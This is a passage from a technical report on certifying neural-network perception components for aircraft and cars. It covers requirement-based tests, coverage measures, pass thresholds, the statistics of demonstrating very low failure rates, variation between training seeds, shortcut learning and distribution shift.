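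| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that a disturbance's name is a poor guide to what it represents. The high average correlation also contradicts the 2020 result less than it seems to, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores. Some of the correlation may only reflect that better networks do better on everything.

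Even a high correlation would be of limited use for certification. It helps a developer choose among networks, but an authority needs to know how often a particular network fails. If every network made five times as many errors in real snow as in artificial snow, the two error rates would correlate perfectly, but the artificial test would understate the real error rate fivefold.

### Tests built from requirements

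Robustness tests usually start from an image and alter it. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written requirement, as conventional software testing does. For example, if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the learned component must not accelerate. The "if" part is the precondition and the rest is the postcondition.

In this method, a program first labels the training images with the terms in the requirement, such as "in the same lane". The testers then fine-tune a generative model on the images that meet the precondition, so that it produces new images of the same kind. Finally, they run the network on the new images and check the postcondition. No one has to define a lane in terms of pixels, and unlike tests that use ordinary image disturbances, every test traces back to a requirement.

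The main evaluation covered 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving. According to separate classifiers, 91.9% of the generated images met their preconditions. With 1,000 tests per requirement, repeated ten times, the method found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. A case study added four requirements for animal photographs.

Some of these failures were not the network's fault. Mozumder and colleagues report false-positive rates below 11.5%, calculated as a share of all tests rather than of failures. For the requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres, the rate was 11.3%. The team examined 30 of the failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the network may have been right not to accelerate. After they retrained the image generator without pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one test in 1,000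 failed, again a false positive. But the requirement also applies when a vehicle is 20 metres ahead, so the new tests probably cover fewer of the situations where it applies.

Another requirement was to slow down at a red or yellow light. The network often failed this requirement, but in the failing images the team checked, the light was far down the road. The team suggests that a developer might add a distance limit to the requirement. In that case, the test would have found a problem with what the Overarching Properties call Intent, not Correctness.

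Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, test whether a network still meets a requirement when something irrelevant to it changes. If *P* is the precondition, *Q* the postcondition, and *x*′ the image *x* with an irrelevant feature altered, the test is whether

(*P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*N*(*x*))) implies (*P*(*x*′) ⇒ *Q*(*N*(*x*′))).

Testers begin with broad features, such as the vehicle in front. An image-editing model makes ten altered versions of each of 100 images that the network handles correctly. Another model compares the versions that cause failures with the originals and describes what changed. The testers then examine narrower features, such as the vehicle's colour or type. This can reveal features that nobody listed, which counting combinations in an ODD would miss. In one case, the method added teal to the list of colours that caused failures.

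The driving network should not accelerate towards a vehicle within 10 metres, whatever the vehicle's colour. But it failed in 39.7% of tests that changed the colour to green, compared with 11.3% for blue. It also failed in 10.5% of tests that changed the vehicle to a truck. A network that detects large rocks on Mars failed in 2.4% of tests that added a dust storm. A runway network could similarly depend on the colour of the grass, and a test like this might reveal that dependence.

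On average 16.3% of the tests failed, but this does not estimate the failure rate in service. The average excludes combinations of requirement and feature for which the broad changes caused no failures, and the tests are not weighted by how common green vehicles are. For the green-light requirement, 63.7% of tests with an altered background failed. Classifiers judged that 84.3% of those images met the precondition, which would leave at least 48% as genuine failures. But Mozumder and colleagues mention that the green light is not always clearly visible even in the original image, and not accelerating when the light can't be seen should hardly count as a fault. For certification, people would have to check the images used in passing tests as well as failing ones, because a pass on an image that does not meet the precondition is not evidence either.

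### Rejecting off-nominal inputs

A rejection test must measure both how many off-nominal inputs the component rejects and how many valid ones it rejects by mistake, because a component that rejected everything would catch every off-nominal input. If one frame in 1,000 is off-nominal, a component that catches 99% of off-nominal frames and wrongly rejects 1% of valid ones will reject 99 off-nominal frames and 999 valid ones in every 100,000. About nine in ten rejections are then false alarms, which may be acceptable if the aircraft can briefly rely on its last known position, but not if each one sounds a warning in the cockpit.

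Black frames and random noise are easy to reject, so a filter that passes a test on them may still let through a sharp picture of a motorway, which is harder to reject. The tester also needs to know which inputs the component should reject, and a vague entry in the operational design domain (ODD), such as "optimal" weather, doesn't specify them.

### Neuron coverage

Since nobody can test every input, researchers have looked for a way to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. Neuron coverage counts the neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input:

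coverage = (number of neurons that exceed *t* at least once) / (number of neurons).

The coverage formula does not include the correct answers, so a set of images on which the network is always wrong can reach 100%. It also ignores which neurons are active together. The taxiing network has 32 on-off neurons. Two images could in principle cover them all by switching on 16 each, although there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible on-off patterns. Tests can therefore reach full coverage without triggering a failure that requires two particular neurons to be active together.

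There is only weak evidence that coverage predicts how well tests find faults. Goodloe found the measure easy to satisfy, and in the MLEAP experiments altered copies of existing images hardly changed it, even though such images can reveal failures. Mozumder and colleagues (2026) add that tests designed to activate particular neurons may not correspond to meaningful changes in the scene. High coverage should not count as evidence that the tests were thorough, although low coverage may point to a part of the network they missed.

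### Setting a pass threshold

ISO/IEC describes a robustness property as one or more thresholds on chosen metrics that must hold for some test data. The thresholds depend on the application, and the stakeholders can approve them before testing begins. If the network fails, the developers return to an earlier step and may plan new tests or change the metrics. This is sensible during development, but in certification it could turn a failure into a pass. The authority therefore needs to see the original threshold and why it changed.

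Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) that the criteria should come from the requirements, but round numbers are more common. The MLEAP project's target for transcribing air traffic control speech was a word error rate of 10%, whatever the noise or accent. A transcript that drops "good morning" and one that turns flight level 240 into 340 can have the same error rate. Galibert and colleagues recognise the problem and write that the error must not exceed what the whole system can tolerate.

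To find that limit, engineers can work backwards from the hazard. Suppose a runway network can cause a hazardous failure condition, for which the allowed probability is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. For simplicity, assume one landing per flight hour, and suppose that the safety assessment allots a tenth of the allowance, 10⁻⁸, to errors caused by a dirty lens. If the lens is dirty on one landing in 1,000, and an independent monitor misses one in 100 of the network's dangerous errors, the probability *p* of a dangerous error on a landing with a dirty lens must satisfy

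10⁻³ × *p* × 10⁻² ≤ 10⁻⁸, so *p* ≤ 10⁻³.

The network passes if it makes a dangerous error on at most one such landing in 1,000, provided there are enough test landings to show this. Without the monitor, the limit would be one in 100,000. If the monitor uses the same dirty camera and misses half the errors, the limit is one in 50,000. The pass threshold therefore depends heavily on equipment that the robustness test does not examine.

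The threshold also has to limit dangerous landings rather than wrong images. At 30 images per second, a network that is wrong 1% of the time makes 18 errors in a one-minute approach. If the errors are scattered, the guidance system can smooth them out, but if they come in a row, the aircraft follows wrong guidance for 0.6 seconds. Accuracy measured on separate images is the same in both cases.

Worst-case accuracy cannot be used in this calculation because it is not a probability. Engineers have to base its limits on the equipment. They set ε from the largest disturbance the camera's specification allows, and the permitted change in output from the error the guidance system can tolerate. If a harmful change within ε exists for some image, they still have to find out whether anything in service could cause it, and how often.

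## How low a failure rate can testing support?

In the dirty-lens example, the network passes if it makes a dangerous error on at most one landing in 1,000. Ten test landings without an error would show very little, because a network that fails on one landing in ten has a 35% chance of completing all ten without an error. The calculation of how many landings would be enough assumes that the test landings are independent and that testers draw them at random from the operational profile.

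### Tests without a failure

Let *p* be the probability that the network fails a randomly chosen test. It passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A network whose failure probability is above the limit being tested would have less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a network that passed is within the limit also depends on how good such networks usually are, so it is not necessarily 95%.

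If one test fails, the probability of at most one failure replaces (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. With two failures, it is about 6.3/*n*.

| Failure probability to support | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | About 47 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion |

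A network that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test. Even one that fails once in 3,000 landings, a third of the dirty-lens limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 landings without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a network would need a failure rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

A developer can also pass by luck. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 landings on average, and after each failed test the developer makes a trivial change and tries again on 2,995 new landings. The chance of passing within five attempts is 23%, so the authority needs to know how many attempts there were.

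### From images to flights

Safety limits for aircraft apply to flight hours, but a camera network processes several images per second. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, showed how to convert between the two. If a program receives *K* inputs per hour, and one wrong output is enough to cause a failure, the probability *P* of failure in *t* hours allows each input a failure probability of

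*p* = −ln(1 − *P*)/(*Kt*) ≈ *P*/(*Kt*).

If the probability of failure over a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹ and the network processes ten inputs per second, the failure probability per input, *p*, can be at most about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing 60,000 independent images without an error supports an upper bound of 0.00005 on the error probability per image. At ten images per second, that bound allows an average of 1.8 errors per hour.

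Images from the same flight are not independent, however. If the sun dazzles the camera in one frame, it probably does so in the next. For *F* flights with *m* frames each, and a correlation *ρ* between the results of any two frames from the same flight, the effective number of independent frames is

*Fm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With 100 flights of 600 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 60,000/300.5, so the 60,000 frames carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.00005 to 0.015. Survey statisticians use this formula for the precision of an average, so combining it with the 3/*n* rule is an approximation. Still, six frames from each flight would already be equivalent to about 171 independent ones, so recording more adds little.

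The developer also has to assume a value for *ρ*, because test results without a failure contain no information about whether failures would cluster. The cautious choice is to set *ρ* to 1 and count flights instead of frames. A hundred flights without a failure then support an upper bound of about 3% on the share of flights with a failure. Flights can also be correlated, for instance if they all used the same runway on the same day.

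When the network's estimates are used to steer the aircraft, its errors also affect the images it receives next. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading for a steering controller. In their model, the aircraft's position at each moment depends on its previous position and the network's previous estimates. They use the model to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. For such a system, whole taxi runs are a better unit to count than images.

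### One in a billion

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running simultaneously.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Having several versions of a program vote doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can test long enough to show that the versions fail independently.

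Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior belief. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours with probability

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It would therefore need to have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

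Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour unreasonable. A system that meets it still has a probability of about 0.1 of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies about 100 million hours for the fleet. Even if the fleet completed all those hours without a failure, the 3/*n* rule would support a bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 30 times the required rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

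The numbers are smaller for cars but still large. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compared self-driving cars with US traffic, which killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, measuring their rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe outcomes need less driving because they are more common. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

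*Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) puts the required distance only in the millions of miles for fleets in California, the United States and China, but at 1.9 billion miles in Sweden, where fatal crashes are very rare. By the 3/*n* rule, ten million miles without a fatal crash would support only an upper limit of 30 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Claiming to match American drivers after so few miles would need further assumptions.

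Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on the failure probability anyone can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developer can do. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

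Developers of conventional aircraft software avoid this problem by trying to find and remove every fault. Littlewood and Strigini accept this as useful evidence for a "probability of perfection", but object when people treat it as proof of a particular failure rate. A perception network usually gets some of its test images wrong, so its developer can hardly claim that it may be perfect and has to rely more heavily on statistics, which provide the weakest evidence for the very low failure rates that matter most.

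### Prior evidence and faster tests

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor count evidence from before the test, such as a good development process, without having to specify a complete prior distribution. The assessor states a single belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most *ε*. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. It places the 90% exactly at *ε* and the other 10% just above *b*, the limit that the developer wants to support. If *θ* is the initial confidence, then after *n* tests without a failure the confidence that *p* ≤ *b* is at least

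*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Establishing with 95% confidence that a network fails at most once in 1,000 tests takes 2,995 tests without prior evidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 needs about 755. One who starts with 50% confidence in that lower rate needs 2,973, and one who starts with 95% needs none. The reduction therefore depends on the assessor's initial confidence, and it is too small to help with the most demanding limits. For a limit of one in a billion, an assessor who is already 90% confident in a rate 100 times lower still needs about 755 million tests.

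Such confidence could come from a track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 50% for the first network of its kind and 90% after eight successes. But in the example above, a success is a network that fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and showing this would take about 300,000 uses without a failure for each of the eight networks. The earlier networks must also be similar enough to the new one to count as evidence, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

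Importance sampling concentrates tests where testers expect failures, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the lens is dirty on one landing in 1,000, and the network fails on 2% of those landings but never fails when the lens is clean. The overall failure rate is 2 in 100,000, so random testing would take 50,000 landings on average to find one failure. If the lens is dirty on half of 1,000 test landings, testers can expect ten failures. Each failure is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so ten failures give an estimated rate of 10 × 0.002/1,000, which equals the true rate of 2 in 100,000.

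Importance sampling also assumes that testers know where the failures are. It can measure a known weakness efficiently, but it provides little protection against failures testers didn't anticipate. The 500 landings with a clean lens had no failures, but they only support an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the failure rate in those conditions. That bound is 300 times the estimate, and clean-lens landings make up 99.9% of actual landings.

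Accelerated testing runs tests faster than the system receives inputs in service. Butler and Finelli show that this works for systems that receive inputs rarely. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time for their target falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs per second to 1.3 years at one input per day. But the designer of a flight control system has little freedom to reduce the number of inputs. Checking whether an answer is right can also take much longer than producing it.

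Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheaper computers had made far more testing possible through emulation. For a network that guides landings, 30 million simulated one-minute approaches would take 57 years on one computer running in real time, but three weeks on 1,000. Three billion would take about seven months on 10,000. The main obstacle is then showing that the simulator and the program that checks the answers are right, because a flaw in either could hide the same failure in all three billion approaches.

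Engineers accelerate tests of mechanical parts by raising the stress on them, for example by running a bearing under excess load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such identifiable stress factor, because failures come from particular combinations of events. The same is true of neural networks.

### Measuring reliability cell by cell

A robustness test produces many results around each labelled image, and it would be useful to count them towards a reliability claim. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, propose a way to do so. They estimate *λ*, the probability that a classifier gives the wrong answer to a random input from service. Their method divides the space of all inputs into small cells and computes

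*λ* = Σ *Op*ᵢ*λ*ᵢ,

where *Op*ᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell *i* and *λ*ᵢ is the error rate within it. This is the same weighting as in stratified testing, but with thousands of tiny strata.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate it on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a unit square. The points could represent red and green traffic lights.

1. They choose cells small enough that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. The smallest distance they find between points with different labels is 0.004013, so they make the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
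2. They estimate each cell's share of use by placing a smooth bump over every recorded point and adding up the bumps.
3. They give each cell the label of the recorded points in it. If a cell has no points, they run the network on random inputs from the cell and take its most common answer as correct. If a cell has points with different labels, they assume that the network always fails there.
4. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the network's answer differs from the cell's label.
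5. They add up the weighted error rates and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty in the estimates.

They also tried the method on two artificial sets of points and on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR10.

| Data | Error on an ordinary test set | Average error over cells | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
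| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low averages for the three sets of points to the robustness of those networks. This is doubtful, because the ordinary test error and the new estimate differ almost tenfold for the sparse points. If the test set also follows the operational profile, both measure the same quantity and should roughly agree however robust the network is.

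Empty cells are a likely cause of the gap. The correct label for an empty cell is set by the network's own majority vote, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the wrong answer counts as correct and the cell's estimated error rate is zero. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, and they admit that this is a strong assumption if it performs very badly in some regions. The gap is much smaller for the dense points, as one would expect if errors in empty cells were being missed.

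The upper bounds also seem to contain a mistake. For the Siemens challenge, Zhao and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.0088. The published bound follows only if the reported variance is actually a standard deviation, or if the calculation omitted the square root. This matters for certification because an authority would rely more on the bound than on the estimate.

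The method is also hard to apply to images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues used another network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most-used cells. Testing the 170,000 cells for the digits took 0.43 seconds per cell, or about 20 hours. The researchers suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming a worst-case error rate for the rest. With 99% coverage and a worst-case rate of 100%, the estimate can't fall below 1%. If developers instead apply the average error rate of the tested cells to the rest, they assume that the network handles rare conditions as well as common ones.

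Another assumption is that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. Real disturbances, such as a shadow across half the image, make some inputs more likely than others. A companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), argues that testers waste effort on harmful changes that are unrealistic or very rare in use. It proposes searching for those that are relatively likely to occur.

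Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the model to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. They picked recorded images at random, rather than testing only the most common cells, then measured the error rate among slightly disturbed copies of each image and weighted the results by the estimated operational profile. For rare errors, they used a sampling method that breaks a small probability into a series of larger ones. For example, it can estimate a probability of one in a million as six steps of one in ten, each of which needs far fewer samples.

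The new weighting appears to count frequency twice. Dong and colleagues assume that the recorded images follow the operational profile, so a random choice among them already selects common conditions more often. For example, if one half of the input space has 90% of use and an error rate of 0.1%, and the other half has 10% of use and an error rate of 2%, the true rate in service is 0.29%. Weighting a representative sample again by how common each condition is would give about 0.12%. The weights would be right for a sample that covers the input space evenly.

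In the experiments, training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimated error for the image collections and the underwater vehicle. For the ground robot, it reduced average precision on ordinary test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, a drop that a robustness score alone would not have revealed. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a trade-off may make the network less reliable overall. They regard several problems as open, including how to estimate the operational profile for images and how to find the correct label where no data exist.

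### Bounds from learning theory

Generalisation bounds from learning theory appear to avoid the need for separate test data, because they use a network's results on the training data to calculate an upper limit on its error on new inputs. They can't use the 3/*n* rule directly, because the training program selected the network for its good results on those data.

Suppose a developer picks from *H* candidate networks. A particular network with failure probability *p* passes *n* tests with a probability of at most e^(−*pn*), so the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most *H* times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

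*p* ≤ (ln *H* + 3)/*n*.

For a single network, ln *H* is zero and the result is 3/*n* again. If a developer tries 100 finished networks on the same test set and keeps one that makes no errors, the bound is 7.6/*n*, only about 2.5 times as high, provided that the developer fixed the 100 candidates before seeing any test results. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, warns that developers may invalidate the guarantee if they do not carefully control how they evaluate several models on the test set.

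Training, by contrast, chooses among every network the weights could represent. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln *H* is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images and no training errors, the bound on the error rate is about 22,000%, which is useless because it exceeds 100%. Supporting an error rate of one in 1,000 would take about 22 billion images. The bound is so loose because it must hold for every possible setting, including those that only memorise the training images.

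Tighter bounds use the fact that training tends to produce networks simpler than their number of weights suggests. If developers could compress the network to 10,000 bits without changing its answers, the same 100,000 images would give a bound of about 7%. Testing the finished network on 100,000 separate images without an error would give a bound of 0.003%, so for large networks a separate test set is usually much better evidence.

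### Conditions missing from the tests

Every bound in this section holds only if the test inputs come from the operational profile, or if testers know the profile well enough to correct for the difference. Cima and colleagues call matching the right input distribution essential for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Peter Bishop noted on a mailing list that driverless cars would need only about a million miles to show a crash rate as good as that of human drivers. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that this is true only under the same range and frequency of conditions. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could yet use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

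A small omission can matter more than the number of tests. Let *q* be the share of service conditions that never occur in the tests. In the worst case the network always fails in them, so the bound becomes

(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*.

If 1% of landings involve low sun on a wet runway and the tests include no such landings, even a billion successful tests cannot support a failure rate below 1%. The usual limit for a hazardous failure condition is one in 10 million. To support that rate, the developer would need evidence that the untested conditions occur in fewer than one in 10 million landings, or that the network also works in them. Airline schedules and weather records are far too imprecise to show that the conditions are that rare.

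## Which faults can survive a good test result?

If the qualification data match actual use and the network passes enough tests to support the required failure rate, the result puts an upper bound on the network's overall failure rate as long as conditions stay the same. It gives little information about conditions that are rare in the data, and none about conditions that arise later or that an attacker creates. It also applies only to the exact network tested.

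### Equal scores, different networks

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks if their seeds differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Such networks may behave very differently on other data. The team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed and tested them on ordinary photographs, on the strongest versions of several artificial disturbances, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in varied settings.

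| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A network's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted how well it handled the disturbances. The networks' scores on ObjectNet were close together, but the networks differed more than those scores suggest. On average, a pair of networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

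D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. The networks differed more from one another on images from a camera type that was absent from training. Two of them assigned similarly reliable probabilities to their answers on the four familiar camera types, but the reliability clearly differed on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, though the team's statistical test suggests that the small sample does not explain the larger variation.

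Recent networks can still score the same on ordinary photographs and differ on disturbed ones. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports eight runs, with different seeds, of a training method meant to make classifiers more robust. Two of the runs both scored 68.5% on ordinary photographs, but they scored 34.2% and 37.6% on disturbed ones. That 3.4-point gap is larger than the method's average gain over ordinary training, which is 2.5 points, although the paper calls the gains stable.

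Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each of 100 digits, a program then tried to prove that no disturbance up to a set size would change a network's answer. It succeeded for 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. Some of this variation may come from the program's limit of five minutes per digit, because a network may withstand the disturbances even if the program finds no proof in time.

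An authority approves one particular network, so how other seeds would have turned out matters only for conditions that the tests measure poorly. Suppose heavy pixelation makes up 0.1% of use, and two networks trained from different seeds score 22.1% and 17.3% in it. Their overall scores then differ by about 0.005 percentage points, which no realistic amount of representative data would reveal. A separate test on 1,000 heavily pixelated images would usually show that one network handles them better.

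Seeds also matter when the developer retrains the network for an update. The new network may match the old one's overall score but do worse in fog, so the developer has to repeat the tests for each condition. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that, in medical imaging, variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one model better than another. Safety measures can be especially unstable. In *PRISM* (2026), collision rates varied so much between training runs of a driving network that the researchers relied mainly on the distance between the planned and recorded paths instead. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but an authority still needs to know the collision rates.

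### Right answers for the wrong reason

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the data but not everywhere the network is used. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network, studied by Winkler and others, that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around spots they already considered cancerous. In practice, the network would examine a patient before a doctor had judged the spot, so there would be no ink.

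A network trained to detect runways could learn to look for approach lights instead. If 98% of the runways in both the development and the qualification data have such lights, the network can find 98% of the runways this way. More data from the same source would only make that estimate more precise. Separate results for runways without lights would expose the fault, if someone had recorded which runways have lights. If every runway in the data has them, the tester needs images in which runways and lights don't appear together, for example ones with the lights edited out.

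Driving networks can use their memory of a place as a shortcut. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined a standard benchmark in which 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They divided the data again so that training and test places did not overlap, trained networks on the original and new versions, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had used for training. On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100, three networks with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had not seen the places before, while a network without sensors scored 1.5 points lower.

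One of the networks lost 6.9 points in places the original version's training drives had covered and only 0.7 elsewhere. It could also map roads outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as visible ones. This memory is useful on a familiar road until roadworks change the layout.

Image classifiers often use the background to identify an object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks on objects pasted onto backgrounds that varied in how closely they related to the object. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related. When the object was removed, six representative networks still predicted its class, from 1,000 possible classes, in 13.3% of cases on average.

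A network can be right to use the background, since runways are on airfields, but this becomes dangerous when it misses an object in an unusual place. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) replaced the backgrounds behind single objects and found that five object detectors missed 90% to 227% more of them. One detector missed 159% more objects, but its average precision, a common summary score, fell by only about 7%. Average precision covers all confidence thresholds, while a working system uses one, which may explain some of the difference. The detectors also raised fewer false alarms, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

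Checks on the shape of the output can also miss shortcuts. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes how networks that label image regions can outline an object correctly but give it the wrong label when a related cue changes. A monitor that accepts any runway-shaped outline would not catch a taxiway mislabelled as a runway.

A test that changes the cue can expose a shortcut, but someone first has to suspect that cue. Records of how the developers collected the data are therefore useful evidence. For example, a reviewer who reads that every runway image came from an airport with approach lights knows to test the network on runways without them.

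### Changes after approval

Repeating a data collection carefully can still produce a different test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, although their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the networks had not simply adapted to the old test set.

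*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces part of the problem to how the team matched difficulty. They measured how often people confirmed an image's label and chose new images with the same distribution of confirmation rates. A small group of people gives only a rough measurement of that rate. If 60% of all people would confirm a label, there is a 17% chance that at least eight in a group of ten will. Images whose rates are overestimated in this way can make a new set harder than its measurements suggest. Qualification data can go wrong in the same way if developers match them to the operating conditions using imprecise estimates of, say, visibility.

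The gap persists in newer results. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 networks averaged 79% on the original validation images and 72% on the new set. Wrong labels account for some of the failures. Average accuracy was 23% on the new images that a screening method had flagged because networks failed on them, but 45% on the flagged images with verified labels.

A new site can cause a larger drop. Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two driving networks, which then lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. The network without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. An earlier study by Löwens and others found no such drop, but it used a different network and partly recreated scenes, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

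Camera settings can also affect accuracy. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), twelve networks averaged 54% accuracy with automatic exposure and 31% with random camera settings. The best of them fell from 89% to 52%. Replacing a camera with a newer one could therefore invalidate a test result, even if the network is unchanged.

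Some networks transfer well. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports similar scores at the hospital that supplied the training scans and at other hospitals. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that older tests of distribution shift have become easier for networks trained on huge web datasets. A developer can't assume that a change of site will or won't be harmful.

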